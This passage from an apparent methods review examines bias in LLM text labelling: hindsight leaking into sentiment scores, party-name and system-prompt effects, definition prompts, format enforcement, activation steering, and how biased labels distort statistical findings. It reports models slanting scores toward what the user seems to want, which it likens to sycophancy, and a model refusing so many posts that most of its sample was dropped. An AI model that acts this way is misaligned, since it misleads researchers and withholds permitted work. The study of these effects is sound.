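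The samples are short, with about 21 months before the cutoff and 15 after, and the change in the main coefficient is barely significant (p = 0.046). Gemini 2.5, whose cutoff is January 2025, showed the same pattern, which makes a fluke less likely. Its coefficient was 0.85 before the cutoff and −0.02 after.

Cao and colleagues also forecast each month's returns with a regression fitted only to earlier months. This common safeguard in finance normally keeps information about the future out of a forecast, but it fails here because the model's memory of later events can influence the score, which then carries that information into the regression. The goal-aware forecasts were generally more accurate than the goal-blind ones before the cutoff and less accurate after it.

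First Republic Bank held an earnings call on 24 April 2023, and regulators seized the bank on 1 May. Cao and colleagues asked GPT-5, which provides some of its reasoning, to score the bank's sentiment for the month ending 28 April. With the goal-blind prompt, the model described the executives as cautiously optimistic and gave a score of 0.3. With the goal-aware prompt, it gave −0.55 and referred in its reasoning to "their failure on May 1, 2023", which nobody on the call could have known about. This is a single case, and Cao and colleagues chose it because it was striking.

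Earlier conversation can shift a model's scores even when the prompt doesn't state their purpose. Cao and colleagues preceded the goal-blind prompt with a short exchange in which a user asked whether sentiment scores predict stock returns and the model said they can, modestly. Nothing linked the exchange to the scoring task. The coefficient on the resulting difference in scores was 0.71 before the cutoff, about the same as with the sentence that stated the purpose explicitly. A researcher who chats with a model about her hypothesis and then pastes in her texts could cause the same shift by accident.

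### How much a corrective prompt helped

Cao and colleagues tried to remove the effect by adding a long instruction to the goal-aware prompt. They told the model to choose an initial score, look for places where that score relied on knowledge of the firm's actual stock performance, and then give a final score that penalised any hindsight.

The coefficient for the period before the cutoff fell from 0.68 to 0.37, or about 45%. With controls for the firms' size and value, it fell from 0.72 to 0.43, or about 41%. Both reduced coefficients are significant only at the 10% level, and neither differs significantly from its value after the cutoff. The correction probably helped, but the data are too limited to show how much of the effect remained.

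The instruction was also an odd one to test, because it began by telling the model to find the score that "best predicts returns", the same goal that had caused the problem. A plain request to score only the words in the transcript might have worked better or worse. Cao and colleagues doubt that any prompt could solve the problem completely, because a model can't delete what it learned in training. They cite Lopez-Lira and colleagues (2025), who found that models still recalled economic data after being told not to use it.

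### Why a wish to be helpful could change a score

Cao and colleagues attribute the effect to post-training, in which people reward answers that serve the purpose expressed in the prompt. A model trained this way may treat any mention of a purpose as part of the request. If a user asks for a measure of sentiment but says she wants to predict returns, a score that predicts returns looks more helpful than one that measures only sentiment.

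They model this by letting θ be the sentiment of the call, x the transcript and y the later return. A goal-blind score s is the best estimate of sentiment from the text, s = E[θ | x]. Once the prompt mentions returns, the score becomes a compromise between measuring θ accurately and correlating with y. This resembles sycophancy, except that the model adjusts to what the user seems to need rather than to what she believes.

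Helpfulness is a plausible explanation, but none of the experiments tests it directly. A text predictor with no tendency to please anyone might still link the words "stock returns" to what its training text contains about a company's share price. The test with the earlier chat fits this simpler account at least as well, because that chat mentioned returns without giving the score a purpose. Researchers could test this by adding a prompt sentence that mentions stock returns but gives the score an unrelated use. If the scores shifted just as much, helpfulness would not be needed to explain the shift.

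### Who is responsible

Cao and colleagues conclude that the bias "is not an algorithmic flaw" and that responsibility lies with the people who design the research. They are right that researchers can do the most about it. A researcher can leave the purpose out of her prompt, start a new conversation for each text and check her results on material from after the model's training cutoff. She can't rely on some of the usual protections, such as registering the analysis in advance. Registration stops her from trying many tests and reporting only the best one, but this error can arise from a single test run honestly.

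But someone can be responsible for preventing a bias without causing it. In medical trials, researchers often hide which patients received the drug from the doctors who assess them, because doctors can be biased. This precaution doesn't imply that the trial's design causes the bias. Cao and colleagues themselves attribute the effect to training models to be helpful, which developers chose to do.

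Some researchers also have less control than this view implies. The hidden prompt in a vendor's labelling tool may describe the purpose of the labels. If the model has a memory of earlier chats, one that the researcher has forgotten may supply a hint. A historian can't run the check on material from after the model's training cutoff, because everything she studies happened before it. Researchers should control what they can, but vendors need to disclose their prompts and developers need to measure how much a stated purpose shifts a score.

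### When a cue counts as evidence

A press release about Germani and Spitale's study, on the German science news service idw, advises people to run a question with and without its source and treats a changed result as a likely sign of bias. This is a useful first check, but a party name or an author can be real evidence about what an ambiguous sentence means. Vallejo Vera and Driggers give the example "We should take care of the situation with the immigrants." From a left-wing party, this might be a promise of help, and from a right-wing one, it might be a promise of deportations.

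As in any paired test, whether the cue should affect the label depends on the codebook. The codebook can allow the party's name if the aim is to record what a politician meant, but not if the aim is to record what the words convey. It should also exclude the name when the researcher wants to compare parties, because otherwise assumptions about the parties would partly determine the labels used to compare them.

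The Austrian coding question was about the stance the statement conveyed and included a "neutral or unclear" option for hard cases. This suggests that coders should go by the words, but the question didn't mention party names, so it left open whether coders should take them into account.

If the codebook had allowed the use of party names, much of the party effect would look like sensible inference. The names mainly changed the labels of statements that had seemed neutral, and the choice of party made no systematic difference on subjects where readers have few expectations about the parties. It is less clear whether the models gave the names the right weight. Vallejo Vera and Driggers put every name on every statement, so their experiment can't show whether the names would make labels more accurate in real manifestos. A researcher could test this by restoring the true names and comparing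 the models' labels with those of experts who had read each manifesto in full.

The model uses the party name even when told to ignore it. This is a problem under any codebook, because a researcher who gives that instruction has decided that the name doesn't count as evidence. It may not be leakage, though. Vallejo Vera and Driggers trace the effect to associations in the training text, and knowing where the Freedom Party stands on immigration is not a priority like caution or tact.

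DeepSeek's rating of the Taiwan statement is harder to defend as inference. An author's nationality might help a reader interpret a vague remark about Taiwan, but this statement openly called for recognition, so its meaning was clear. DeepSeek's explanation concerned what a Chinese person should say. That reasoning would fit a codebook only if the task were to judge whether a text follows the official line of its author's country. This is the clearest case of leakage in these experiments, although the task was to rate agreement rather than to assign a label.

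The purpose of a score isn't evidence about what an executive said, but it might clarify a vague request. "Business sentiment" is a loose term, and a human assistant who knew that the score was for a forecast might reasonably pay more attention to remarks about next quarter's orders. If the model were doing this, its scores should also have predicted returns better after the cutoff, but the estimated gain in that period was zero. The margin of error was roughly 0.3 either way, which excludes a gain as large as the 0.68 seen before the cutoff. Cao and colleagues' main result therefore holds despite this objection, even if the reason for it remains uncertain.

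Another way to tell inference from bias is to ask the model for a probability estimate separately from its choice or label. In an experiment in *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong* (2026), models chose between a safe and a risky investment after viewing images that had no bearing on the payoff. Positive images raised the share of risky choices by 16.8 percentage points but hardly changed the models' estimates of the probability that the risky investment was good. If the models had treated the images as evidence, those estimates should have changed too. A political scientist could adapt this check by asking for a tweet's label in one request and the probability that its author opposes abortion in another. If the author's name changed the labels but not the probabilities, that would be good reason to think the model wasn't using the name as evidence.

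## Experiments that change the system prompt and other instructions

Party names and stated purposes are a small part of what a model reads before it labels a tweet. The researcher's other instructions, and any system prompt a vendor has added, can also introduce priorities that the task doesn't call for. But instructions are the researcher's easiest way to keep such priorities out, so it matters how well they work.

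### Naming the audience in the system prompt

Some products tell the model who is using them. Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025), in *Position is Power*, tested whether it matters where this information appears. They identified the user as one of 50 kinds of people, including Christians, nationalists and union leaders, in either the system prompt or the user's own message. They tested six commercial models from 2024, one smaller and one larger from each of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

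For each of the 50 audiences, every model wrote 200 words about each of the 50 groups. A sentiment classifier then scored how negative each description was, from 0 to 1. If s(i, j) is the score of a description of group j written for audience i, the bias for group j is:

B(j) = highest s(i, j) − lowest s(i, j), across all audiences i

A model that described centrists equally negatively to every audience would score 0 for centrists. Neumann and colleagues averaged the scores over all 50 groups. The table shows how much higher this average was when the system prompt named the audience than when the user's message did.

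| Developer | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | −0.003 (GPT-4o-mini) | 0.127 (GPT-4o) |
| Anthropic | 0.227 (Claude 3.5 Haiku) | 0.335 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |
| Google | 0.062 (Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B) | 0.197 (Gemini 1.5 Pro) |

The system prompt had the larger effect on every model except GPT-4o-mini, and each developer's larger model showed a bigger difference than its smaller one. Model size alone can't explain these results, because Claude 3.5 Haiku showed a bigger difference than the larger models from OpenAI and Google. The measure depends on extremes, so one odd description out of 50 can raise a group's score.

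A more serious problem with the comparison is that the system prompt also told the model to answer in a way that "stays true to the nature of this identity", while the user's message did not. When the system prompt said the user was a socialist, Claude 3.5 Sonnet described centrists as people who protect an unequal status quo. When the user's message said so, it described them neutrally, as people who take ideas from both left and right. The extra instruction may have caused this difference. The experiment shows that a system prompt of this kind can change descriptions a great deal, but not how much of the change comes from stating the identity in the system prompt instead of the user's message.

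A second experiment was closer to a narrow analytic task. The models ranked four cases by priority in each of 40 scenarios, such as organ transplants and loan approvals. The user's identity should not have affected the order, since the user was not one of the cases. Neumann and colleagues compared rankings with Kendall's τ, which without ties is:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

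Gemini 1.5 Pro ranked the transplant cases A, B, C, D when the user's message said that the user was Black, and A, C, B, D when the system prompt said so. One of the six pairs of cases changed order, so τ is (5 − 1) ÷ 6, or about 0.67. The model also switched to slang in the second answer.

For five of the six models, all but Claude 3.5 Haiku, the rankings differed more from those given with no audience when the system prompt named the audience than when the user's message did. When the prompts only hinted at an identity through hobbies and habits, the larger models' rankings changed more when the hints were in the user's message. Some of the changes may also be noise, because the models' answers can vary between runs and each case was more urgent than a common default in just one respect, which often left no obviously right order.

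The results still matter to a researcher who uses a vendor's labelling tool, because the tool's hidden prompt may describe the vendor's typical customers.

### Whether a value measured in conversation carries over to a task

Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, varied the task in which a model makes a choice. Five models, from Llama 3.1 8B to Claude Sonnet 4.6, repeatedly chose between two countries from a set of 15. Some questions were about taste, such as which country has "better vibes", while others were more factual, such as which has the higher life expectancy. The models answered each question either on its own or as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script.

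The researchers compared every pair of contexts for each model and question, and the choices differed significantly in 37% of the 300 comparisons. The rate was also 37% for Llama 3.3 70B alone. Rewording the question changed that model's choices significantly in only 10% of comparisons, and changing the randomness setting did so in 5%, about what chance alone would produce.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to context, with significant differences in 33 of its 60 comparisons. Even on life expectancy, its choices differed in six of ten comparisons. The shifts on factual questions were usually small, though. The average gap in rank between countries of the Global North and South changed across contexts by 0.4 places on factual questions and by 1.9 places on matters of taste.

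The bare question also shifted the rankings. Compared with their own averages across contexts, all five models ranked northern countries higher when they answered the bare question and southern countries higher when they wrote a video script. An opinion test that uses bare questions therefore measures a model in one particular context, not at a neutral baseline.

Trhlik and colleagues also had the models choose among 50 outcomes, such as saving a life or receiving a sum of money, and estimated how much of one outcome each model would trade for another. The models' ranking of the outcomes was stable, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between contexts. But for the median pair, the highest exchange rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest.

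These shifts could reflect a change in the model's own preferences, but a model writing a Reddit post, for example, may instead be choosing what a Reddit user would be likely to say, which is arguably part of doing the job well. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the two explanations. They also did not test labelling, which is another context.

Other researchers have compared what models say about themselves with what they do. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) borrows two terms from economics. A model's stated preferences are the principles it expresses in answer to general questions, and its revealed preferences are those its decisions show in concrete situations. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) compared the two in 25 models by turning questionnaire statements about four personality traits into matching scenarios. The models' self-reports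 predicted their behaviour poorly, and often failed to predict which models would show a trait more strongly. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) lists other studies that found substantial gaps of this kind.

A value measured in conversation only weakly predicts what a model will do in a task. Asking a model to be neutral may not change its answers much. When Debevc and colleagues told models to answer a political questionnaire as a centrist, the models' answers stayed close to those they gave without a persona.

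### How many mistakes a better prompt corrects

A more promising approach is to tell the model exactly what the labels mean. Casanova and colleagues tested this with nine models, the largest being DeepSeek-V3, on five datasets of harmful posts. Two datasets came from Twitter, and the others came from game chats, comments on Fox News articles and the Jigsaw collection of forum comments. Each model labelled 1,000 posts from each dataset with every prompt.

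The simplest prompt gave only the name of the task. Others added the dataset's own definition, four labelled examples, or both. For two more prompts, a program called DSPy chose the examples by testing candidates on 100 labelled posts and keeping those that gave the highest accuracy. The team also ran the three simplest prompts on two less sensitive tasks, detecting irony and telling subjective sentences from objective ones. The table shows average accuracy across the nine models.

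| Prompt | Harmful posts | Irony and subjectivity |
|---|---|---|
| Task name only | 80.3% | 65.1% |
| Dataset's definition | 82.0% | 68.5% |
| Four examples | 81.5% | 78.8% |
| Definition and four examples | 81.6% | – |
| Examples chosen by DSPy | 80.2% | – |
| Definition and examples chosen by DSPy | 81.5% | – |
| Definition from another dataset | 80.0% | – |

On harmful posts, no prompt raised average accuracy by more than two points. Selecting examples automatically made two of the three Llama models worse, and the smallest model's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 72.3%.

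Adding the dataset's definition changed 11.3% of the labels. By a rough calculation from these averages, it corrected about 6.5 of every 100 labels and made about 4.8 correct ones wrong, a net gain of less than two. About 20 of every 100 labels were wrong to begin with, so the definition corrected about a third of the mistakes.

The rescue rate across all prompts was similar, at 34.8%. That average includes prompts with deliberately wrong definitions, but they didn't cause the low rate, because prompts with the right definition did no better. Rates for individual models ranged from 27.8% for Qwen-2.5-72B to 44.2% for Mistral-Small-24B, and larger models weren't consistently easier to correct.

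The models also stated their confidence in each label. New prompts corrected 51.8% of the mistakes that a model had made with 60% to 70% confidence, but only 20.8% of those made with more than 90%. A researcher who checks only the labels a model is unsure about would therefore miss the mistakes that a new prompt is least likely to fix. However, some of these confident mistakes may be errors in the gold labels, in which case the model would be right not to change its answer.

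Casanova and colleagues then tried to correct mistakes over three turns. They showed six of the models their earlier answers and confidence, adding examples in the first turn, the definition in the second and a request to reconsider in the third. The share of mistakes corrected rose from 7.5% after the first turn to 16.3% after the second and 18.7% after the third. Among mistakes made with more than 90% confidence, it reached only 8.5%. A single new prompt had corrected more, perhaps because a model that sees its earlier answer tends to repeat it. If so, starting a new conversation is better than trying to correct the model in the same one.

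In this test, Llama 3.1 8B refused to classify so many posts that the team had to drop 78.8% of its sample. This is one of the few documented cases of refusals disrupting a labelling task.

On irony and subjectivity, four examples raised accuracy by almost 14 points and corrected 45.0% of the mistakes. Models' default concept of toxicity may be harder to change than their concept of irony, as one would expect if safety training had shaped their concept of toxicity. But the models also made many more mistakes on irony and subjectivity before they were given examples, so there were more to correct.

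### How well the model's own concept fits the definition

Casanova and colleagues think that definitions change so little because a model already has its own concept of toxicity. To measure how well that concept fits a dataset, they asked each model to describe in its own words what counts as toxic (or hateful, or offensive). Separate software, called a sentence encoder, turned this description and the dataset's definition into two lists of numbers, u and v. The fit is the cosine similarity of the two lists:

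fit = (u · v) ÷ (|u| × |v|)

A fit closer to 1 means the encoder represents the two texts as more similar in meaning. Casanova and colleagues averaged the fit over six encoders and called the average definition-specific familiarity.

Across 54 pairs of model and dataset, including the second Jigsaw dataset, the fit between a model's concept and the dataset's definition correlated strongly with accuracy, at 0.74. Much of that correlation comes from differences between datasets. For example, the models' concepts fitted Jigsaw's definition worst, and Jigsaw was also the hardest of the main datasets. After controlling for the dataset, the correlation was 0.41 (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 0.62), so models whose concept was closer to the definition still tended to label the same dataset more accurately. A model's ability to reproduce the dataset's texts from memory did not predict higher accuracy.

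A correlation of 0.41 means fit accounts for about 17% of the differences in accuracy that remain between models on the same dataset. The 54 pairs come from only nine models, so they aren't fully independent. The correlations for irony and subjectivity (0.34) and for stance (about 0.30) were also positive, but they are based on fewer pairs.

The measure is a kind of self-report, and self-reports generally predict models' behaviour poorly. It may work better here because describing what counts as toxic is much closer to the labelling task than describing one's personality. It also takes little work, since a researcher needs only her definition and a few prompts. She could use it to decide which models to test, but it is too weak to replace a test against human labels.

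A poor fit may have causes other than leakage. A model may count swearing as toxic because safety training made it cautious, or because people often use "toxic" to include swearing. Casanova and colleagues couldn't separate these causes because all nine models had been through post-training.

### Why a model that is easy to steer is easy to mislead

The team also gave the models definitions from other datasets. With two narrow definitions, which required an attack on somebody's race, religion, gender or other identity, the models underused the harmful label by 7 to 12 percentage points. With two broad ones, which included rudeness or veiled insults, they overused it by 9 to 13 points. The definitions clearly affected the models' labels, even though the models corrected only about a third of their mistakes.

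The models' confidence averaged 87.0% with only the task name and between 85.0% and 90.6% with each definition, right or wrong, so it didn't show when a definition was wrong. A model can't detect that a researcher has pasted in the wrong definition, so its confidence at best reflects how clearly a post fits the definition it was given.

For the same reason, following instructions closely can raise or lower accuracy. Suppose a player writes "Learn to play, you idiot", and a narrow definition in the instructions leads a model to change its label from harmful to harmless. The change corrects a mistake if the human labels cover only hatred toward groups, but introduces one if they cover insults between players. The model has followed the instructions equally well in both cases, and it can't tell which case it is in because it has no access to the human labels.

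Mistral-Small-24B fits this account well, with the highest rescue rate of the nine models and the highest corruption rate under any single wrong definition. Across all nine, however, the correlation between a model's overall rescue rate and its average corruption rate is only about 0.3, by a rough calculation from the published figures. A model can be hard to correct and still be easy to mislead. Llama 3.1 70B had one of the lowest rescue rates (31.3%), but its accuracy varied by 9.1 points between its best prompt and its worst wrong definition, more than that of any other model.

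Casanova and colleagues report that one wrong definition, from the Fox News dataset, had a slightly higher average accuracy than the right ones (82.6% compared with 82.0%). But its average leaves out the Fox News comments, for which it would have been the right definition. These comments are among the hardest to label, so the comparison favours the wrong definition.

### Rewriting a vague prompt

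Suppose the political scientist also wants to count abusive replies to her tweets. She might start with "Is this reply toxic?", which leaves the model to decide whether swearing counts, or harsh words about a politician, or an insult that the author quotes in order to condemn it. A more explicit version could read:

> Label one reply to a tweet about abortion. A reply is toxic if it insults, threatens or demeans a person or group. Swearing that targets nobody is not toxic. Harsh criticism of a law, a party or an opinion is not toxic. A threat is toxic even if it is polite. An insult that the author quotes only to condemn it is not toxic. Judge only the words of the reply. Use "unclear" only if you cannot tell whom an insult targets. Answer with exactly one of these labels: toxic, not toxic, unclear.

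The definition is meant to reduce how much the model's own caution or leniency shifts the labels. Kotte's safety and depersonalised prompts changed the model's role but did not define the labels. Casanova and colleagues' results suggest that a definition alone would improve accuracy only slightly, although it could change the number of replies labelled toxic by much more.

The boundary cases have the same purpose and cover the replies on which a cautious model and a lenient one would be most likely to differ. One of Casanova and colleagues' narrow definitions included a similar note that profanity without an attack on an identity group was not hate speech. Models given that definition under-used the harmful label by 12.1 points, compared with 7.2 for the other narrow definition, which had no such note. The two definitions also differed in other ways, but the note probably contributed to the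 greater under-use.

The instruction to judge only the words might reduce the influence of names and other cues, but she shouldn't rely on it. In the Austrian experiment, models reacted to party names even when told to ignore them. Changing the text may work better. In *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025) put the names of 1,319 politicians into 450 political sentences and had seven models label the sentiment toward each politician. The labels changed with the name, and larger models had stronger and more consistent biases. Replacing the real names with plausible fictional ones partly solved the problem.

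"Unclear" gives the model an alternative to guessing. A cautious model might overuse it, much as models overused "Neutral" for Bengali comments when their instructions recommended it, so the prompt allows "Unclear" for only one reason. The prompt's last line should prevent unrequested comments, but it may not prevent refusals.

She also doesn't mention in the prompt that she expects more abuse from one side, so the model has less opportunity to slant its answers toward that expectation.

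This prompt is only an illustration, and she would need to test both it and the vague version on a few hundred human-labelled replies. She should report the rescue and corruption rates separately for replies from each side of the debate.

### Fixed answer formats

A researcher can request an answer format and also enforce it with software that stops the model from generating any token that would break the format. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) recommends enforcing the format and gives an example in which every answer must contain a whole number from 0 to 2 and can also include a written explanation.

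If the format allows only the labels, the model can't add unrequested comments. But it also can't refuse, so it has to label texts it would otherwise have declined to judge. The researcher keeps those rows but has no sign that anything was wrong with them. Adding "refused" to the permitted answers might solve this, though some models could start to overuse it.

Enforcement lowers most models' accuracy only slightly on simple classification. *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers* (2026) compared enforced and free answers from six models on five datasets. With Gemma 4 31B, enforcement changed whether the answer was correct for at most 0.05% of texts in any dataset. The smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, lost much more accuracy on Banking77, a set of bank customers' questions, where enforcement turned 11.59% of answers from right to wrong and 1.66% from wrong to right.

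The effect of enforcing a format depends on more than model size. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that enforcement lowered accuracy by 1.2 percentage points for Qwen3-8B and 25.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B, though the two models are about the same size. *BoN Appetit Team at LeWiDi-2025* (2025) reports that enforcement sometimes made the model print blank lines until it ran out of space in an annotation contest, so the team stopped using it.

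The choice of permitted answers can also affect accuracy. *Lost in Space* (Hamilton and Mimno, 2025) tested five answer formats on models from four families and found that all of them classified most accurately when they answered with real numbers. Starting answers with a space improved performance by 5% to 10% because of how models split text into tokens. *The Format Tax* (2026) found that structured answers improved accuracy in a few cases, mostly on logic puzzles and for reasons specific to each model.

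These results concern accuracy, so they don't show whether a format changes the direction of a model's errors, though it might. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026) used questions with many valid answers and found that just asking for a structured reply changed which answers the models gave and made them less varied. If the same happens with ambiguous tweets, a format could make a model favour one category more strongly. The study didn't test this, because its questions had no wrong answers.

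### Training on human labels or choosing another model

A researcher can fine-tune a model (train it further) on texts that people have labelled, instead of describing the labels in a prompt. This requires an open-weight model or a provider that offers fine-tuning, and enough labelled texts to set some aside for testing.

There is little direct evidence. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) trained a classifier to sort models' answers to political questions by stance, and it did significantly better than the same classifier without the training. Training on labels can therefore improve stance detection, but a higher average score doesn't mean that the remaining errors are evenly spread. A test of leakage would compare the false benign and false alarm rates before and after training, or repeat a paired test on the trained model.

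In principle, fine-tuning could reduce a model's shifts toward caution or neutrality and remove unrequested comments, because the training examples would contain only labels. But the model would also learn the annotators' prejudices, such as the bias against African American English in the standard Jigsaw labels.

Choosing another model takes less work. In Casanova and colleagues' tests, the nine models' average accuracy ranged from 76.7% to 83.3% with only the task name, and from 80.1% to 83.3% with the right definition. But models with similar accuracy can still differ greatly in the direction of their errors, so a researcher should also compare their false benign and false alarm rates.

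Casanova and colleagues found that changing the definition moved accuracy by about 9 points on average across five datasets, while changing the model moved it by 5 on average. The 9-point average compares only definitions that were wrong for the dataset. They conclude that the definition matters more than the model, but they base this on a 17-point change in the Fox News comments, which had the largest swing of the five datasets. The definition may still matter more, but probably by less than they claim.

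### Adjusting a model's activations

Researchers who can run an open-weight model themselves can also change its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes a text. *Activation Steering for Bias Mitigation* (2025) describes the basic method, using GPT-2 Large, a model from 2019. The first step is to run the model on neutral and biased sentences and find the layers where a simple classifier can best tell the two apart from the activations. The difference between the averages at such a layer gives a steering vector:

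v = average activation for neutral sentences − average activation for biased sentences

While the model writes, software adds v, multiplied by a chosen strength, to the activations at that layer. Too low a strength barely changes the output, and too high a strength can make the model's writing worse. *FairSteer* (2025) tries to limit this harm by applying the correction only when a classifier detects bias in the activations.

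*Activation Steering for Bias Mitigation* applied the method to text generation, where a small change in tone can be an improvement. But in labelling, a vector that makes a model less negative about a group might also make it miss real hostility toward that group, which would raise the false benign rate.

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) applied steering to sentiment labelling. Six open-weight models with 14 to 70 billion parameters labelled sentences that were each written in both African American English and Standard American English. The researchers compared steering with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small number of added parameters. Their measure of consistency is highest when a model gives both versions of a sentence the same label. This paired test can show whether dialect affects the labels, but not whether the labels are right.

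Dialect is easier to study with steering vectors than caution is, because researchers can write the same sentence in two dialects and compute the vector from the difference. It is less clear which pairs of texts would isolate a model's tendency to label abortion tweets "none". These studies did not test steering against that tendency or against the tendency to give answers the researcher seems to want.

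## What biased labels do to the conclusions of a data analysis

Most researchers do more than count labels. The political scientist may want to know whether one group of users posts more hateful tweets than another, or whether hateful tweets became more common after a court ruling. These comparisons can be wrong even when the model's total is correct.

### Gaps that shrink and gaps that appear

Suppose that 60% of the tweets from one group and 20% of those from another are truly hateful, and that the model has the same error rates for both. The prevalence formula, rearranged, puts the share that the model labels hateful at FAR + p(1 − FBR − FAR), where p is the true share. The FAR at the front is the same for both groups and cancels when she subtracts one share from the other, so:

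reported gap = true gap × (1 − FBR − FAR)

Zephyr's error rates on hate speech are an FBR of 0.316 and a FAR of 0.239, which give a factor of 0.445. The measured rates would be about 51% and 33%, so the 40-point gap would shrink to about 18 points. Mistral's higher FAR lowers the factor to 0.345, which would shrink the gap to about 14 points.

She would still correctly identify which group is more hateful, but a smaller gap is harder to tell from chance. By a rough calculation, she would need about six times as many tweets to detect this gap with Zephyr's labels as with correct ones. If the true gap were 5 points, Zephyr's labels would shrink it to about 2, and she might well report that the groups don't differ.

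Unequal error rates are more dangerous, because they can create a gap where none exists. The numbers in this table are invented.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True prevalence | 20% | 20% |
| FBR | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| FAR | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Hateful tweets that the model flags, as a share of all tweets | 16% | 16% |
| Harmless tweets that the model flags, as a share of all tweets | 8% | 20% |
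| Reported prevalence | 24% | 36% |

A significance test won't detect this error. With 1,000 tweets from each group, chance alone would produce such a large gap far less than once in a million tries, and collecting more tweets would only make the false result look more certain. If 25% of group A's tweets were truly hateful, the model would label 27.5% of A's tweets and 36% of B's as hateful, even though A's true rate is higher.

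The false alarm rate could differ between groups of users. For example, a model that mistakes swearing for hostility will flag more harmless tweets from people who swear among friends. A model that is cautious about the names of ethnic or religious groups could also flag more harmless tweets from users who mention those names often.

Even highly accurate labels can lead to such errors. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, simulated a regression on labels that were 90% accurate. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 40% of the time.

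Comparisons over time have the same weakness. Kotte warns that a researcher who switches models mid-project could reverse her conclusion without changing her analysis. A switch from Zephyr to Mistral, for example, would look like a surge in hatred.

### How often the conclusion changes

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often a model's labels lead to a different finding than human labels do. They use "hacking" to mean any wrong conclusion that results from the choice of model, prompt or settings, even if the choice was honest. The name comes from p-hacking, the practice of trying different analyses until one gives a significant result.

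The study used 37 labelling tasks from 21 datasets, on subjects such as stance, ideology, hate speech and misinformation. Eighteen models, from Llama 3.2 1B to GPT-4o, produced 13 million labels using five to seven prompts per task. The researchers then tested 2,361 hypotheses, each comparing two groups of texts. One hypothesis was that Conservative manifestos in Britain contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour manifestos. About half of the comparisons grouped the texts by information that came with them, such as the author's sex, and the rest grouped them by a keyword such as "Trump".

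For each hypothesis, Baumann and colleagues ran the same regression with the human labels and with a model's labels, and checked whether the two results agreed at the 5% significance level. Using the model's labels could produce a difference that the human labels did not show (a Type I error), hide one that they did show (Type II) or reverse its direction (Type S). Even when both regressions found a difference in the same direction, the size estimated from the model's labels could be wrong (Type M).

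| Labels from | Overall risk | Type I: false difference | Type II: missed difference | Type S: reversed difference | Type M: average error in size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 50.3% | 25.8% | 59.1% | 15.7% | 77.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6% | 29.3% | 37.0% | 6.9% | 48.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 31.6% | 25.7% | 32.4% | 5.0% | 41.5% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 31.8% | 26.9% | 32.4% | 4.2% | 42.2% |
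| GPT-4o | 31.2% | 26.3% | 31.7% | 4.3% | 40.5% |
| Random labels | 52.6% | 8.0% | 93.0% | 4.3% | – |

The overall risk is half the sum of the Type I, II and S rates, which amounts to assuming that half of the hypotheses are true. For GPT-4o the assumption matters little. Its labels would lead to a wrong conclusion 26% of the time if no group differences existed, and 36% of the time if all of them did. (A list of advice at the end of the paper gives the range as about 27% for the largest models and 47% for the smallest, slightly lower than the 31% and 50% in the main results.)

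Random labels hide nearly every real difference between groups and rarely create a false one. GPT-4o's labels created false differences more than three times as often. Errors that are equally common in each group tend to shrink the gap between groups, so many of these false differences probably come from error rates that differ between the groups. For several models and tasks, the models' labels also led to more wrong conclusions than labels with the same F1 score but randomly placed errors. The models' errors therefore seem systematic, but Baumann and colleagues did not test whether default values caused them.

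Some of the disagreements are less serious than they sound. If the human labels give a p-value of 0.06 and the model's labels give 0.04, the study counts an error, although the results are nearly the same. The Type I error rate approached 70% for hypotheses close to the significance threshold. But errors were also common far from the threshold, and the estimates changed little when the team checked for uncertainty in the human results. The team had also removed texts on which annotators disagreed, so a real collection would probably contain harder texts.

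These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. But increasing size alone brought diminishing returns. Moving from the 1B to the 8B Llama model cut the risk by almost 14 points, and the move from 8B to 70B cut it by only 5 more.

A good validation score gives only limited reassurance. In one task, labels with an F1 score of 0.93 still led to wrong conclusions half the time. The risk of a wrong conclusion was as low as 5% for detecting humour and above 65% for some models on ideology, factuality and framing. The risk didn't correlate with how well human annotators agreed, so a researcher can't assume that a task people find easy is safe to automate.

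The wording of a prompt may affect errors much more than Baumann and colleagues' results suggest. They report that prompt design accounted for less than 1% of the explained variation in errors, but their regression explained only 15% of the total variation. It included only a prompt's level of detail and whether it contained examples as measures of prompt design. It also controlled for the F1 score, which a better prompt can raise.

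### Choosing the labels to get a result

A dishonest researcher could try many models and prompts and report only the combination that supports her claim. In the study, at least one combination produced a statistically significant difference for 94.4% of the hypotheses where no real difference existed. Where there was a real difference, at least one combination missed it in 98.1% of cases, and at least one reversed it in 68.3%.

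The paper's abstract says that a handful of prompt paraphrases is enough to do this, though the search also covered all 18 models, which makes at least 90 combinations per task. Some false results are bound to occur in that many attempts. But even with only the seven best models, which a reviewer would probably accept, some combination produced a false difference for 69.7% of the hypotheses, and some combination hid a real one for 68.1%.

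In ordinary p-hacking the data are fixed, so a sceptical reader can analyse them in other ways. Here the researcher has chosen the data, and even if she publishes her labels and code, a reader can't see the prompts she discarded. Baumann and colleagues recommend that researchers register their models and prompts in advance and report the results from all of them. This would also help an honest researcher, who might otherwise stop at the first prompt that gives a plausible answer.

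### Correcting a total with known error rates

If a researcher knows a model's error rates, she can solve the prevalence formula for the true share:

true prevalence = (reported prevalence − FAR) ÷ (1 − FBR − FAR)

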